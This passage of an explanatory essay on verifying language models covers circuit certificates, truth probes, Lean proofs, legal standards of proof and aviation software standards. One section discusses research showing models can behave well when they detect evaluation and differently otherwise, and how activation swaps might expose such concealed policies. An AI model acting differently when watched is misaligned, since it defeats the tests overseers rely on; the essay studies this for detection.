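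Researchers usually test circuits by trying many candidates on one batch of prompts and reporting the best score, which is often too high because the winner was partly lucky. When He and colleagues imitated this practice with claims that were false by half a percentage point, the claims passed 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. With their certificates, none passed in 3,600 attempts. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) had already developed tests that remain valid however often a researcher looks at the results, but those tests apply to a single circuit chosen in advance.

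### Which claims the researchers certified

He and colleagues used these methods to compare models that perform equally well. They trained 30 small networks to read a sequence of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 were always right, but they evidently used different numbers of units. The smallest set of units that could carry the answer with a success rate above 90 per cent had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

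The same was true of language models on the task with Mary and John. Five models had GPT-2 small's architecture and differed from one another only in random seed. At the 90 per cent threshold, each needed two heads, while GPT-2 small needed three. At 95 per cent, two of the five models needed three heads and the rest still needed two.

These experiments also suggest that a strict enough test can single out one answer, at least about *where* a model carries a piece of information. In each of the five models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads passed the 90 per cent threshold. There could still be more than one correct description of what the two heads compute.

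The researchers then tested seven newer models, with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on up to three tasks each: the one with two names, recalling a country's capital, and answering a multiple-choice question about an object's colour. For each combination of model and task, they used a search to propose sets of heads and a pilot study to estimate how often those sets succeeded. Before starting the test, they wrote down their claims, the candidate sets and the expected number of trials. They used a new pair of prompts for every trial in the test.

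The researchers certified 220 of 223 claims, each with a permitted error of 0.05. Each claim took between 32 and 45,329 trials, and the number fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the certified claims. Because the permitted error applied to each claim separately, a few certificates could have been wrong. But when the researchers tested the certified sets on a separate sample of prompts, every set exceeded its threshold, though five did so by too little for the sample to be conclusive.

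All three failures came from the smallest model, at a threshold of 98 per cent. The most frequently tested heads had succeeded between 98.04 and 98.10 per cent of the time. If the true rate was 98.04 per cent, a certificate would need over 700,000 trials on average, but the budget was 200,000.

Each of the 220 certificates established that some set of at most k heads, when it received the donor's activations at the last word, would make the model prefer the donor's answer more often than a stated threshold. The thresholds ran from 50 to 98 per cent. (He and colleagues also certified, in a separate set of tests, that in several models refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in the activations.)

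Such a certificate covers only the inputs that the trials sampled. For capitals, the inputs combined six sentence patterns, such as "The capital of France is", with 67 countries, giving about 26,000 pairs of prompts. The Dallas prompt is not among them because it asks about a state and requires an extra step. A deductive guarantee about a circuit can cover a whole region of inputs without sampling, but nobody has one for a language model of this size.

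The certificates are also consistent with what Méloux and colleagues found. One example is enough to prove that some small set of heads is sufficient, and the claim stays true if 84 other sets are sufficient too. To prove that *no* smaller set is sufficient, a researcher has to rule out every smaller set. He and colleagues certified 118 claims of this second kind. Ruling out each head in a model individually at the 90 per cent threshold took at most 2,560 trials, but ruling out every pair took between about 110,000 and 330,000. They could determine the exact size of the smallest sufficient set in only six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

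These experiments concern where a model carries the information that determines its answer. For recalling capitals, two attention heads were enough in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while related models with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three, though all three models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate. The number of heads does not show whether a model retrieves a stored fact about a country or completes a familiar phrase. Testing that would require donor prompts for which the two hypotheses predict different answers.

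### When behaviour cannot settle the question

If D* is zero, more trials of the same kind won't help distinguish the mechanisms. He and colleagues built an example from two small, noisy networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one that is a one-way chain. In both networks, the output after two steps matches the input about 57.8 per cent of the time, whatever the starting state. Someone who can only set the input and read the output after two steps will therefore never learn which network they have. If they can also record one unit in between, about 17 trials are enough to identify the network with odds of 20 to 1.

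Partial access can leave the same problem. In networks like the first one, He and colleagues tried to measure how strongly the units depend on one another. When they recorded three of the four units after a single step, networks with very different values of this measure produced identical data. For some networks, any valid 95 per cent interval had to cover at least 84 per cent of the measure's possible range on average, however many trials they ran.

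Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a similar result about whether a model is aligned, which roughly means whether it follows its developers' intended norms in all circumstances. The theorem assumes that evaluators observe only a finite set of interactions, that a model can respond to clues that it is being evaluated, and that two possible policies agree in every tested interaction but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test based on behaviour in that evaluation can distinguish the two policies.

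Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that crosses a bridge over lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, the bridge has blue guardrails. One policy always avoids lava, while another avoids it only when there are guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Both get perfect scores. Running more layouts with guardrails would not show which policy the agent uses, just as testing Jayabahu's probe on more rounds with allies would not help.

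The theorem follows almost immediately from its third assumption, so it doesn't show that any model in use has such a policy. Santos-Grueiro's experiment provides some evidence that a model could have one. Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama-3.2-3B comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behave differently when the same intent was only implicit.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests look more like ordinary use. Suppose a model is equally likely to be in a test or in use, and what it sees carries I nats of information about which one it is in (a nat is a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms). Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any given action can then differ between tests and use by at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. That limit would be tight enough for a common minor fault, but too loose for a rare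 action that could do great harm.

Access to a model's internals could help because two policies with the same outputs may have different activations. If a model behaves differently when tested, some of its activations must carry the information that it is being tested. Researchers could look for those activations and, during a test, replace them with activations from ordinary use. If the model then misbehaved, they would have good evidence of a policy that had not shown up in normal testing, provided the swap had not simply disrupted the model.

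If the model continued to behave well, the researchers would have learned much less than if it had misbehaved. They might have replaced the wrong activations, or other neurons might have carried the same information. Yavuz found cases where either of two separate subsets of neurons could change the answer. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial rule that happens to work in tests. Showing that a model has no concealed policy would also require ruling out every set of activations that might carry one. In experiments by He and colleagues, it took over 100,000 trials to rule out just the pairs of attention heads in a small model.

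## Whether reading what a model represents shows that its output is true

Suppose that researchers solve every problem with probes and experiments and build a detector that reads, without error, what a language model represents as true. The person at the screen sees "true" beside "Austin". She can now be certain of something about the model, but to reach a conclusion about Texas she has to reason like this:

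1. The model represents "Austin is the capital of Texas" as true.
2. If the model represents a statement of this kind as true, then the statement is true.
3. So Austin is the capital of Texas.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the detector provides evidence only for premise 1. Premise 2 is about how the model's representations relate to the world, so examining the model alone cannot support it.

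### How the second premise can fail

A model can give a false answer that it represents as true. It might have learned the rule that a state's capital is its largest city, and so represent "The capital of Texas is Houston" as true. Its information can also be out of date, as it would be if Texas moved its capital after training ended. Or it might have learned from text that was wrong, such as passages that give Australia's capital as Sydney. In each case, a detector that perfectly read what the model represents as true would label a false answer "true".

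Suppose a model represents 1,000 statements about capitals as true, and 930 of them are true. A detector that reads the model perfectly would mark all 1,000 as true, including the 70 false ones. Improving a detector can therefore correct its misreadings of the model, but not these 70 errors, which are the model's own.

A model may represent some statements more confidently than others, and a reading that captured these differences would probably help. But someone would still have to check how often the confidently represented statements are true, which is premise 2 in numerical form. An error repeated throughout the training text could easily produce high confidence.

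One can also define premise 1 so that it guarantees the conclusion. In Dretske's sense of "information", a model carries the information that Austin is the capital of Texas only if Austin *is* the capital. But then nobody could establish premise 1 just by reading the model, because the premise would include a claim about Texas. On Harding's criteria, by contrast, activations represent something only if they could misrepresent it, so the meaning of "represent" itself allows premise 1 to be true and the conclusion false.

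Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that the truth of an answer depends on things outside the model, so no signal inside the model can guarantee that an answer is true in every case. In the Houston case, every internal measurement would be the same before and after the move, so a method that certified "Austin" before the move would also certify it afterwards, when the answer is false. This rules out a guarantee, but an internal signal could still be right nearly all the time.

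### Truths that the input settles

This argument does not apply to questions whose answers depend only on the prompt, such as whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. Researchers can also label such questions exactly, because they need only logic.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, lists of premises, each with a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in 600 cases. In the other 600, the conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not" or a swapped name. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe on its activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, and classified 89.8 per cent of all the conclusions correctly. The problems came from 30 patterns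 of argument, and the researchers always tested the probe on a pattern that was not in its training data.

The probe might have been detecting which conclusions sounded plausible. To check, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the model's activations for the conclusion alone. Without premises, nothing determines whether a conclusion follows, but this probe still scored 0.817. Supplying the premises of a different problem gave 0.828. A large part of the original signal therefore did not depend on the argument. The problem was worst for conclusions the researchers had negated, where the probe trained without premises scored 0.933.

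They then looked at cases where plausibility could not help much. In a "role swap", two things in the conclusion trade places, so the altered sentence is still grammatical and uses the same words. They also built a second task, in which an ant moves around a grid ("move 3 units left; move 2 units up") and the model has to say whether a given final position is correct. Each wrong position was the correct one for another ant, so no position looked less likely than any other.

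| Test | AUROC with the full problem | AUROC with the conclusion alone |
|---|---|---|
| All logic problems | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| Role swaps | 0.915 | 0.592 |
| Ant, 2 or 3 moves | 0.704 | 0.500 |
| Ant, 4 to 6 moves | 0.581 | 0.500 |

The role swaps are good evidence that the activations carry some information about validity itself, although there were only 46. The results for the ant are much weaker. Villuri and colleagues think the model couldn't keep track of the longer paths, in which case there was little for a probe to find.

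Most of what the probe found in the small model could also be recovered from the model's output scores, though not from its answers alone. Before answering, the model computes one score for "yes" and another for "no", and it outputs whichever is higher. The difference between the two scores distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The "yes" score was always higher, so the model always answered "yes", but the difference was usually smaller for invalid conclusions. When the researchers subtracted a constant from the difference, estimated from other patterns of argument, the model's accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. In a version of the model with 8 billion parameters, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.989 and the difference in scores reached 0.980.

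Even a probe that made no mistakes on this task would show only that a conclusion follows from its premises. The premises "Houston is the capital of Texas" and "Dallas is in Texas" imply that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Houston, which is false. A user who needs certainty about validity can work through the argument herself or give it to a logic program instead of relying on a probe.

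### Truths about the world

Logic alone cannot supply the labels for a medical question. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models represent how well the evidence supports a clinical claim. The study covered 22 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 20,611 claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low.

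Linear probes recovered some information about the grade from every model, with a median AUROC of 0.718. The grades that the models stated when asked were nearly worthless. Their median rank correlation with the correct grades was −0.03, or 0.08 when the prompt included examples, compared with 0.34 for the probes. (Six of the models gave no usable grades without examples, and the first of these figures leaves them out.)

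Tayebi Arasteh also reports that the probes chose the right grade about 47 per cent of the time and the models about 22 per cent, where random guessing would give 25. This comparison makes the probes look better than they are. A program that always answered "low" would have been right 48.5 per cent of the time, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The correlations are better evidence that the models' activations contained information the models failed to state.

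The activations seem to have carried mostly information about vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words and fragments of words reached 0.789, higher than any of the 22 probes, and adding the activations to it did not improve its score for any model. Probes trained on two grading systems and tested on a third scored about 0.52, close to guessing. So the study doesn't establish that the models represent the strength of evidence, which would be the clinical version of premise 1.

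The correct grades came from outside the models. Tayebi Arasteh took them from four sources:

| Source | Claims | Basis of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | Its published grades for preventive care |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | Its findings on public health programmes |
| Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports | 19,870 | How each trial's automated risk-of-bias score ranked against the others |
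| A catalogue of medical reversals | 395 | How strong the evidence appeared before the reversal |

About 96 per cent of the grades therefore came from an automated score that ranked trials against one another, and few came from a panel of experts. If that score measures the strength of evidence poorly, a probe that predicts the score well will also measure it poorly.

The reversals show why even perfect grades would not be enough to establish that a claim is true. Each one is a standard practice that a randomised trial later overturned. Tayebi Arasteh labelled these claims false but kept their earlier grade, which was nearly always "high". A detector that read the strength of the earlier evidence perfectly would correctly mark nearly all of them as well supported, but a doctor who took this to mean that the treatments worked would be wrong.

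### Grounding and truth

An answer is grounded in a source if the source supports everything in it. Grounding is easier to check than truth because a checker can compare the answer with the source. Karpowicz argues that this kind of support can have a certificate, and proves when a computer can carry out the check. But he also points out that an answer can be correct without support, or supported but false. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, last year's atlas would still support the answer "Austin", which would now be false. Someone who guessed "Houston" without having heard the news would be correct but have no support for the answer.

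Some detectors that people call truth detectors are closer to grounding detectors. Obeso and colleagues, for example, labelled each item in their training data by whether a web search supported it. A high score from a probe trained on such labels predicts that a search would support the answer. To conclude that the answer is true, the user must also assume that the sources are right on this point.

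This is still progress, because atlases and medical guidelines have publishers, dates and corrections that let people investigate their reliability without understanding a neural network. But someone has to decide which sources to accept, and Karpowicz thinks no model can make that choice for its users.

### Answers that people can check without trusting the model

If a model states that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying the two numbers, whether the model represented the statement as true or produced it by luck. The user needs neither premise 1 nor premise 2, because the output contains what she needs to check it.

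Proofs in Lean extend this to much harder mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. Given two even numbers, k + k and m + m, a proof must show that their sum equals n + n for some whole number n. It does this by setting n to k + m and rearranging (k + k) + (m + m) into (k + m) + (k + m). The kernel, a fairly small program at the centre of Lean, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

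The kernel uses no information about where a proof came from. A reader has to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it, but not the proof's author, whether that is a person or a language model. The reader should also look at which axioms the proof assumes, since Lean lets people add their own. Lean also accepts a placeholder for a missing step, with a warning.

However, the check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so 2 − 3 is defined as 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that two different numbers can have a difference of 0. The proof is correct, but a reader who took "difference" in its ordinary sense would draw a false conclusion from it. Statements in research mathematics can rely on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could have a similar effect.

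### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of these problems, and that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results. The rest had only ordinary written arguments, which an expert has to follow line by line.

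A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof. Lean's kernel catches sign errors in formal proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the results without a Lean proof.

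If a truth probe's scores had correlated with correctness on earlier proofs, mathematicians could use them to decide which arguments in those manuscripts to examine first. They would still need to examine the arguments that scored high, whereas a Lean proof makes most of that work unnecessary.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this. Comparing the two is far less work than checking a proof, because the reader has to study only the statement and the definitions it uses, but it requires someone who understands the problem.

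Independent reviewers have examined only some of OpenAI's results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the 722 manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He considered seven of them relevant and found that only one had a formal Lean proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reported in late November that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had still not passed review. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof.

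The most informative review is of an earlier result, OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof together. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, and the Lean proof is good evidence for it. But Lean's kernel never checked the argument in the paper, which is what a mathematician would read to learn why the theorem is true.

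## Whether a high enough probability ever counts as proof

Lean's kernel can check a proof about even numbers, but nobody can derive the capital of Texas from axioms, so the user has only a probability that the answer is correct. At a base rate of 50 per cent, a "true" from the imaginary detector makes "Austin" 95.2 per cent likely to be correct. A detector with low enough error rates could prove answers correct if proof is just a very high probability, but not if proof differs from probability in kind. People have argued over this in law, where courts must decide what happened without being certain, and in mathematics, where a quick random test can make a claim almost certain without proving it.

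### Statistics and testimony in court

To win a civil case in the United States, a plaintiff usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers commonly read as a probability above 50 per cent. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, discusses a well-known case in which that reading gives a strange result. A bus injures Jones, but she cannot identify it and there are no witnesses. She sues the Blue Bus Company because it operates 90 per cent of the buses in the area. On this evidence, the probability that one of the company's buses hit her is 90 per cent, but many philosophers and legal theorists think she should lose.

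In *Legal Standards of Proof*, Silva describes a similar pair of cases from Michael Blome-Tillmann. In the first, the organisers of a rodeo issued no tickets. They count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 paid. They sue John, who was there. On this evidence alone, he is 70 per cent likely to have got in without paying, but courts would typically not find against him. In the second case, a police officer testifies to seeing John climb the fence. The organisers can win this case, even if the testimony also makes it only 70 per cent likely that John got in without paying.

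Courts may accept testimony as proof while rejecting statistics that give a higher probability. Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* compares two lawsuits over a taxi accident. In one, the only evidence is that the Red Taxi company operates 75 per cent of the taxis in town. In the other, red and green taxis are equally common, and the victim, who identifies colours correctly in 70 per cent of tests, says that the taxi was red. Courts are much more likely to find against Red Taxi in the second lawsuit, although the probability that the taxi was red is lower. Philosophers call this the proof paradox.

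Chiao does not think the intuition behind the paradox should settle the matter. A witness's testimony also depends on a generalisation, about how well people see and remember, and he argues that we always have some reason to prefer more accurate verdicts. In 100 accidents like Jones's, a court that always blamed the Blue Bus Company would be right about 90 times. But it would also make that company pay for every accident that a red bus caused, and the red company would never pay. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) argue in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* that the prospect of a harsher sentence encourages people to behave well only if the sentence depends on what they do. Fairness and deterrence are good reasons for a court to want more than statistics, but they don't show that someone asking about the capital of Texas has inadequate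 evidence, because she isn't punishing anyone.

Other philosophers look for a fault in the statistics as evidence. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that evidence against a defendant needs an appropriate causal connection to what he did. The officer saw John on the fence because John was on the fence, whereas the attendance figures would be nearly the same whether or not he paid. Gardiner points out a difficulty. If John is innocent, his guilt caused nothing, so the court would have to know whether he was guilty before it could know whether it had the right kind of evidence. (Requiring evidence to be sensitive to the truth leads to a similar problem.)

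### Normic support

Martin Smith proposed an account in 2018 that avoids this problem. Evidence normically supports a claim if having that evidence when the claim is false would require more explanation than having it when the claim is true. If a video clearly shows a prisoner attacking a guard but she didn't do it, there must be some special explanation, such as tampering with the recording. Now suppose the only evidence against her is that 99 of the 100 prisoners in the yard took part. If she was the one who didn't, no special explanation is needed, because the evidence already implies that one prisoner stood aside. A court can apply this test without first knowing whether she is guilty.

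How often something happens does not determine whether it needs explaining. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, a given ticket is 99.9999 per cent likely to lose, but if it wins, nobody has to look for a malfunction. Adding more tickets raises the probability of losing without changing this. Silva combines Smith's idea with the usual standard for civil cases to give two conditions:

P(p | e) > t, and e normically supports p,

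where t is a suitable threshold. On this standard, the difference between probable and proved is one of kind, since a claim can pass any threshold short of certainty and still fail the second condition.

Blome-Tillmann objected in 2020 that bare statistics can sometimes meet the second condition. In his fictional case, the organisers of a bullfight sue Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, for gatecrashing. Again only 300 of 1,000 spectators paid, but this time anonymous opponents of bullfighting have claimed responsibility for the gatecrashing. Bullfighting is disapproved of by 86 per cent of people aged 20 to 25 and 83 per cent of people who have studied social sciences or humanities. Luis's attendance would be puzzling if he had paid, but not if he had gatecrashed as a protester. The figures therefore seem to give normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed, yet it would be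 wrong to find against him because of what other people think.

One reply is that an explanation can be harder to find without being more necessary. Luis may be one of the few students who enjoy bullfighting, or someone he fancied may have invited him. Silva takes this reply seriously but constructs a case that avoids it. In the new case, Luis belongs to a family that has sent a protester to almost every bullfight for 15 years. Security staff almost always recognise the protester and refuse entry, and the protester almost always finds another way in. Nobody has seen Luis himself at a bullfight before. Silva assumes that a court should not treat his family as grounds for holding him liable.

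Silva accepts that bare statistics can sometimes provide normic support. He says this support comes from character evidence based on what we know of a person's goal-directed dispositions (roughly, settled tendencies to pursue certain aims), and he argues that Smith's solution survives once we understand this. Whether or not he is right about Luis, the need to explain a failure of statistical evidence depends on what people know about where the statistics come from, not on the label "statistical".

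### A risk score and a DNA match

Schmidt and colleagues applied Smith's test to two kinds of software that American courts have used. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence that a judge had based partly on a score from COMPAS, a program that rated him as likely to reoffend. COMPAS compares a person's criminal record and interview answers with data about similar people. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individualised sentence. The court accepted that the score described a group and not him in particular, but it let the sentence stand because the judge had also considered other information about him.

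Schmidt and colleagues argue that the score could not have justified a severe sentence by itself. If someone with a high score never reoffends, nothing abnormal has happened, since people with the same features often don't. They put the program's accuracy at about 65 per cent. They contrast the score with a mother's testimony that her son has been taking harder drugs and breaking the law more often for years. If he suddenly stopped, people could reasonably ask why.

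The second case concerns Martell Chubbs, whom police arrested in 2012 for a murder committed in 1977. Only DNA connected him to the crime. A program called TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion in favour of the DNA being his and not that of some unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues start from 800,000 possible suspects, their estimate of California's Black male population in 1977, and treat each man as equally likely to be the source. The odds that the DNA came from Chubbs are then

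(1 / 800,000) × 1.62 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2 × 10¹²,

or about two trillion to one. They describe Chubbs as convicted on this evidence, but a news headline in their own list of references reports that he pleaded no contest, so no jury had to decide whether the number was enough.

Even these odds seem at first to fail Smith's test, because very unlikely coincidences do sometimes happen. Schmidt and colleagues answer that a court can ask what best explains the match. If Chubbs was the source, a single chain of events explains why the DNA at the scene matches his. If he wasn't, another man left the DNA, and it matches Chubbs's by an extraordinary coincidence. They argue that evidence always gives normic support to its best explanation, so the match gives the claim that Chubbs was the source the kind of support that a conviction requires.

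This argument works only for extreme probabilities. If a match made someone 95 per cent likely to be the source, Schmidt and colleagues say, a false match would not be much of a coincidence, and the evidence would still be a bare statistic. They don't say where between 95 per cent and two trillion to one the change occurs, and they allow that the boundary may be fuzzy. On their account, then, a large enough increase in probability can change the kind of evidence a match provides. But high probability alone is not enough. In a lottery with two trillion tickets, a given ticket is just as likely to lose, but its losing would not explain any of the evidence.

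The figures also have to be right. The laboratory that first analysed the sample estimated that one Black person in 10,000 would match it. At that rate, about 80 of the 800,000 men would match by coincidence, and the probability that Chubbs was the source would be about 1.2 per cent. Companies usually keep the code of such programs secret, which makes it hard for a defendant to find out why two calculations differ so much.

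### The proposed rule on AI evidence

A judge has to admit a program's output as evidence before a jury can decide how much it proves. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin identifies a gap in the American rules. Experts must show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. A federal advisory committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would have applied the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

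Rule 707 is not in force. Furman (2026), the committee's chair, wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee had revised the draft in May 2026 but did not recommend acting on it for now. The new version would need another round of public comment. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is necessary at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

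The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In a note, the committee advises that if nobody can explain the process, a court should usually find that the party offering the output has not shown it to be reliable. But the party could still show this if an expert described how developers trained the system and showed, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. A good enough track record could therefore allow a jury to consider an unexplained output. The judge would only have to find it more likely than not that the output was reliable, and the jury could still decide that it didn't prove the case.

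### A random test for prime numbers

Mathematicians face the same question, without the concern of fairness to a defendant. They can quickly check whether a large odd number n is prime with the Miller–Rabin test. They first write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd. In each round, they choose a base a at random from 1 to n − 1 and find the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n. They then square that remainder and divide by n to get the next one, repeating until they have s remainders in all. The number passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or any remainder is n − 1.

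Every odd prime passes with every base. A composite number (a product of smaller numbers) usually fails. For n = 9, s is 3 and d is 1, and the base 2 gives the remainders 2, 4 and 7, so 9 fails. Only two of its eight possible bases, 1 and 8, let it pass. Michael Rabin proved that no odd composite number passes with more than a quarter of its bases. If the tester chooses a new base at random for each round, the probability that a composite number passes twenty rounds is therefore at most

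(1/4)²⁰ = 1 / 1,099,511,627,776,

which is less than one in a trillion. The probability that a number is composite given that it passed also depends on the base rate. About one in 345 odd numbers with 300 digits is prime, so if someone picks one of these numbers at random and it passes twenty rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about one in 3 billion.

Mathematicians would still not say that the twenty rounds had proved n to be prime. Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that they have no good epistemic reason to reject this kind of evidence. They accept proofs that leave out steps, are extremely long and complicated, or depend partly on computers. The chance of an unnoticed mistake in such a proof may well be greater than one in a trillion. If mathematicians want assurance that a statement is true, the random test can provide more of it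 than such a proof.

Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that ordinary proofs have an advantage that Fallis had missed. A proof is transferable if another expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps. A report that n passed with twenty listed bases is not transferable. A reader can repeat the arithmetic, but the figure of one in a trillion applies only if the author chose the bases at random, and the reader has to take the author's word for that. An author who wanted to pass off a composite number as prime could have searched for twenty bases with which it passes the test.

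The reader can choose twenty bases of her own and rerun the test, which would give her evidence as good as an honest author's. Easwaran's reply therefore explains why a community whose members check one another's work might insist on proofs, but it doesn't show that the test gives weak evidence to the person who runs it.

In principle, the same test could also prove that n is prime. No composite number passes with more than a quarter of its bases, so if n passed with more than a quarter, it would have to be prime. Each earlier base would only raise the probability, and the one that took the total past a quarter would complete the proof. A 300-digit number has too many bases for anyone ever to try a quarter of them.

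### The detector by both standards

Suppose the display reads "true" but "Austin" is wrong. If the user knows only that the detector passes 5 per cent of false answers, she has nothing further to explain, because this answer was one of that 5 per cent. Her evidence is like the Blue Bus Company's share of the traffic. The argument from the DNA case doesn't help her either, since a probability of 95.2 per cent is almost exactly the level at which Schmidt and colleagues think it fails.

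However, the victim in the taxi case was wrong in 30 per cent of tests, and a defender of Smith's account would say that each of her mistakes still needs an explanation, such as poor light. So a known error rate does not rule out normic support, which requires that the detector mark a false answer as true only when something interferes with its normal working. Nobody has shown that truth probes meet this condition, and the experiments on rival properties give a reason to doubt it. A probe that tracked popular belief would mark a popular mistake as true while working normally.

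Evidence about the mechanism could give her better grounds for believing the answer. Suppose she knew that the model had retrieved a stored fact about Texas, and that its training text contained many reliable statements of state capitals. If the answer were still wrong, there would need to be an explanation, such as the capital having recently moved to Houston. Much of this support would come from her knowledge of how people write about capitals, and the internal evidence would show that this knowledge applied to this answer.

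A higher probability is sometimes worth more than normic support. A friend who is right about capitals 70 per cent of the time might provide normic support, if his mistakes always have some special explanation. Someone who only wants the right answer should still prefer the detector.

The detector compares less well with the primality test. Rabin's limit of a quarter holds for every odd composite number, because the randomness comes from the tester's choice of bases. The detector's 5 per cent is an average over the false answers in a test, so the detector could reject nearly all of them and still pass "Sydney" as the capital of Australia every time. Running it again would not help, since the same prompt produces the same activations and the same score. If twenty readings made independent errors at a rate of 5 per cent, a false answer would pass all of them about once in 10²⁶ cases, but if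 they all made the same errors, the rate would still be 5 per cent.

Some evidence about a model's internals is closer to the primality test. He et al. drew their own prompts at random, so a theorem could bound the chance that they certified a false claim about attention heads. No similar theorem bounds how often a truth probe will pass a false answer in ordinary use, because researchers don't choose the questions people ask or the mistakes a model makes.

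Part of the detector's evidence is transferable by Easwaran's standard. Another expert with the weights and the probe could recompute the score of 0.97 without trusting anyone's choice of random numbers. But she could not derive the capital of Texas from that score by steps she could check. She would have to trust other researchers' labels and test results, or label some answers herself. To label this answer, she would have to look up the capital.

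## What standards for learned systems accept as verification

Engineers often can't prove that a system will never fail, so they usually agree on a standard for using it and check that the system meets it. The operator of the imaginary reference service did this by accepting "Austin" because the AUROC was good and the score was high. That rule was far laxer than anything in aviation, where regulators have decades of experience with software that can kill people and are now adapting their standards to systems that learn.

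### How aviation verifies ordinary software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the European standards body EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It requires more evidence when a software failure could have worse consequences. Its five levels run from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure would have no effect on safety.

Suppose a requirement reads "if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, sound a warning". A developer writes code to do this and records which lines fulfil the requirement. This record provides traceability, which has to work in both directions, so every requirement needs code that fulfils it and every piece of code needs a requirement that explains why it is there.

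Testers then try cases based on the requirement, such as 400 feet with the gear up and 400 feet with it down, while a tool records which parts of the code run. The share that runs is the structural coverage. If a line never runs, the testers may have missed a case, the requirements may be incomplete, or the line may be unnecessary. At Level C, every statement has to run at least once. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition (here, the height and the gear) can change the outcome by itself.

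A program can pass all its tests and still fail on a combination of inputs that nobody tried, so meeting DO-178C does not strictly prove that the software is correct. A supplement to the standard lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. Meeting the standard also does not give the software a numerical failure rate. The method relies on people being able to read the requirement, the code and the test, and see that they match.

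### Why a network's weights do not fit

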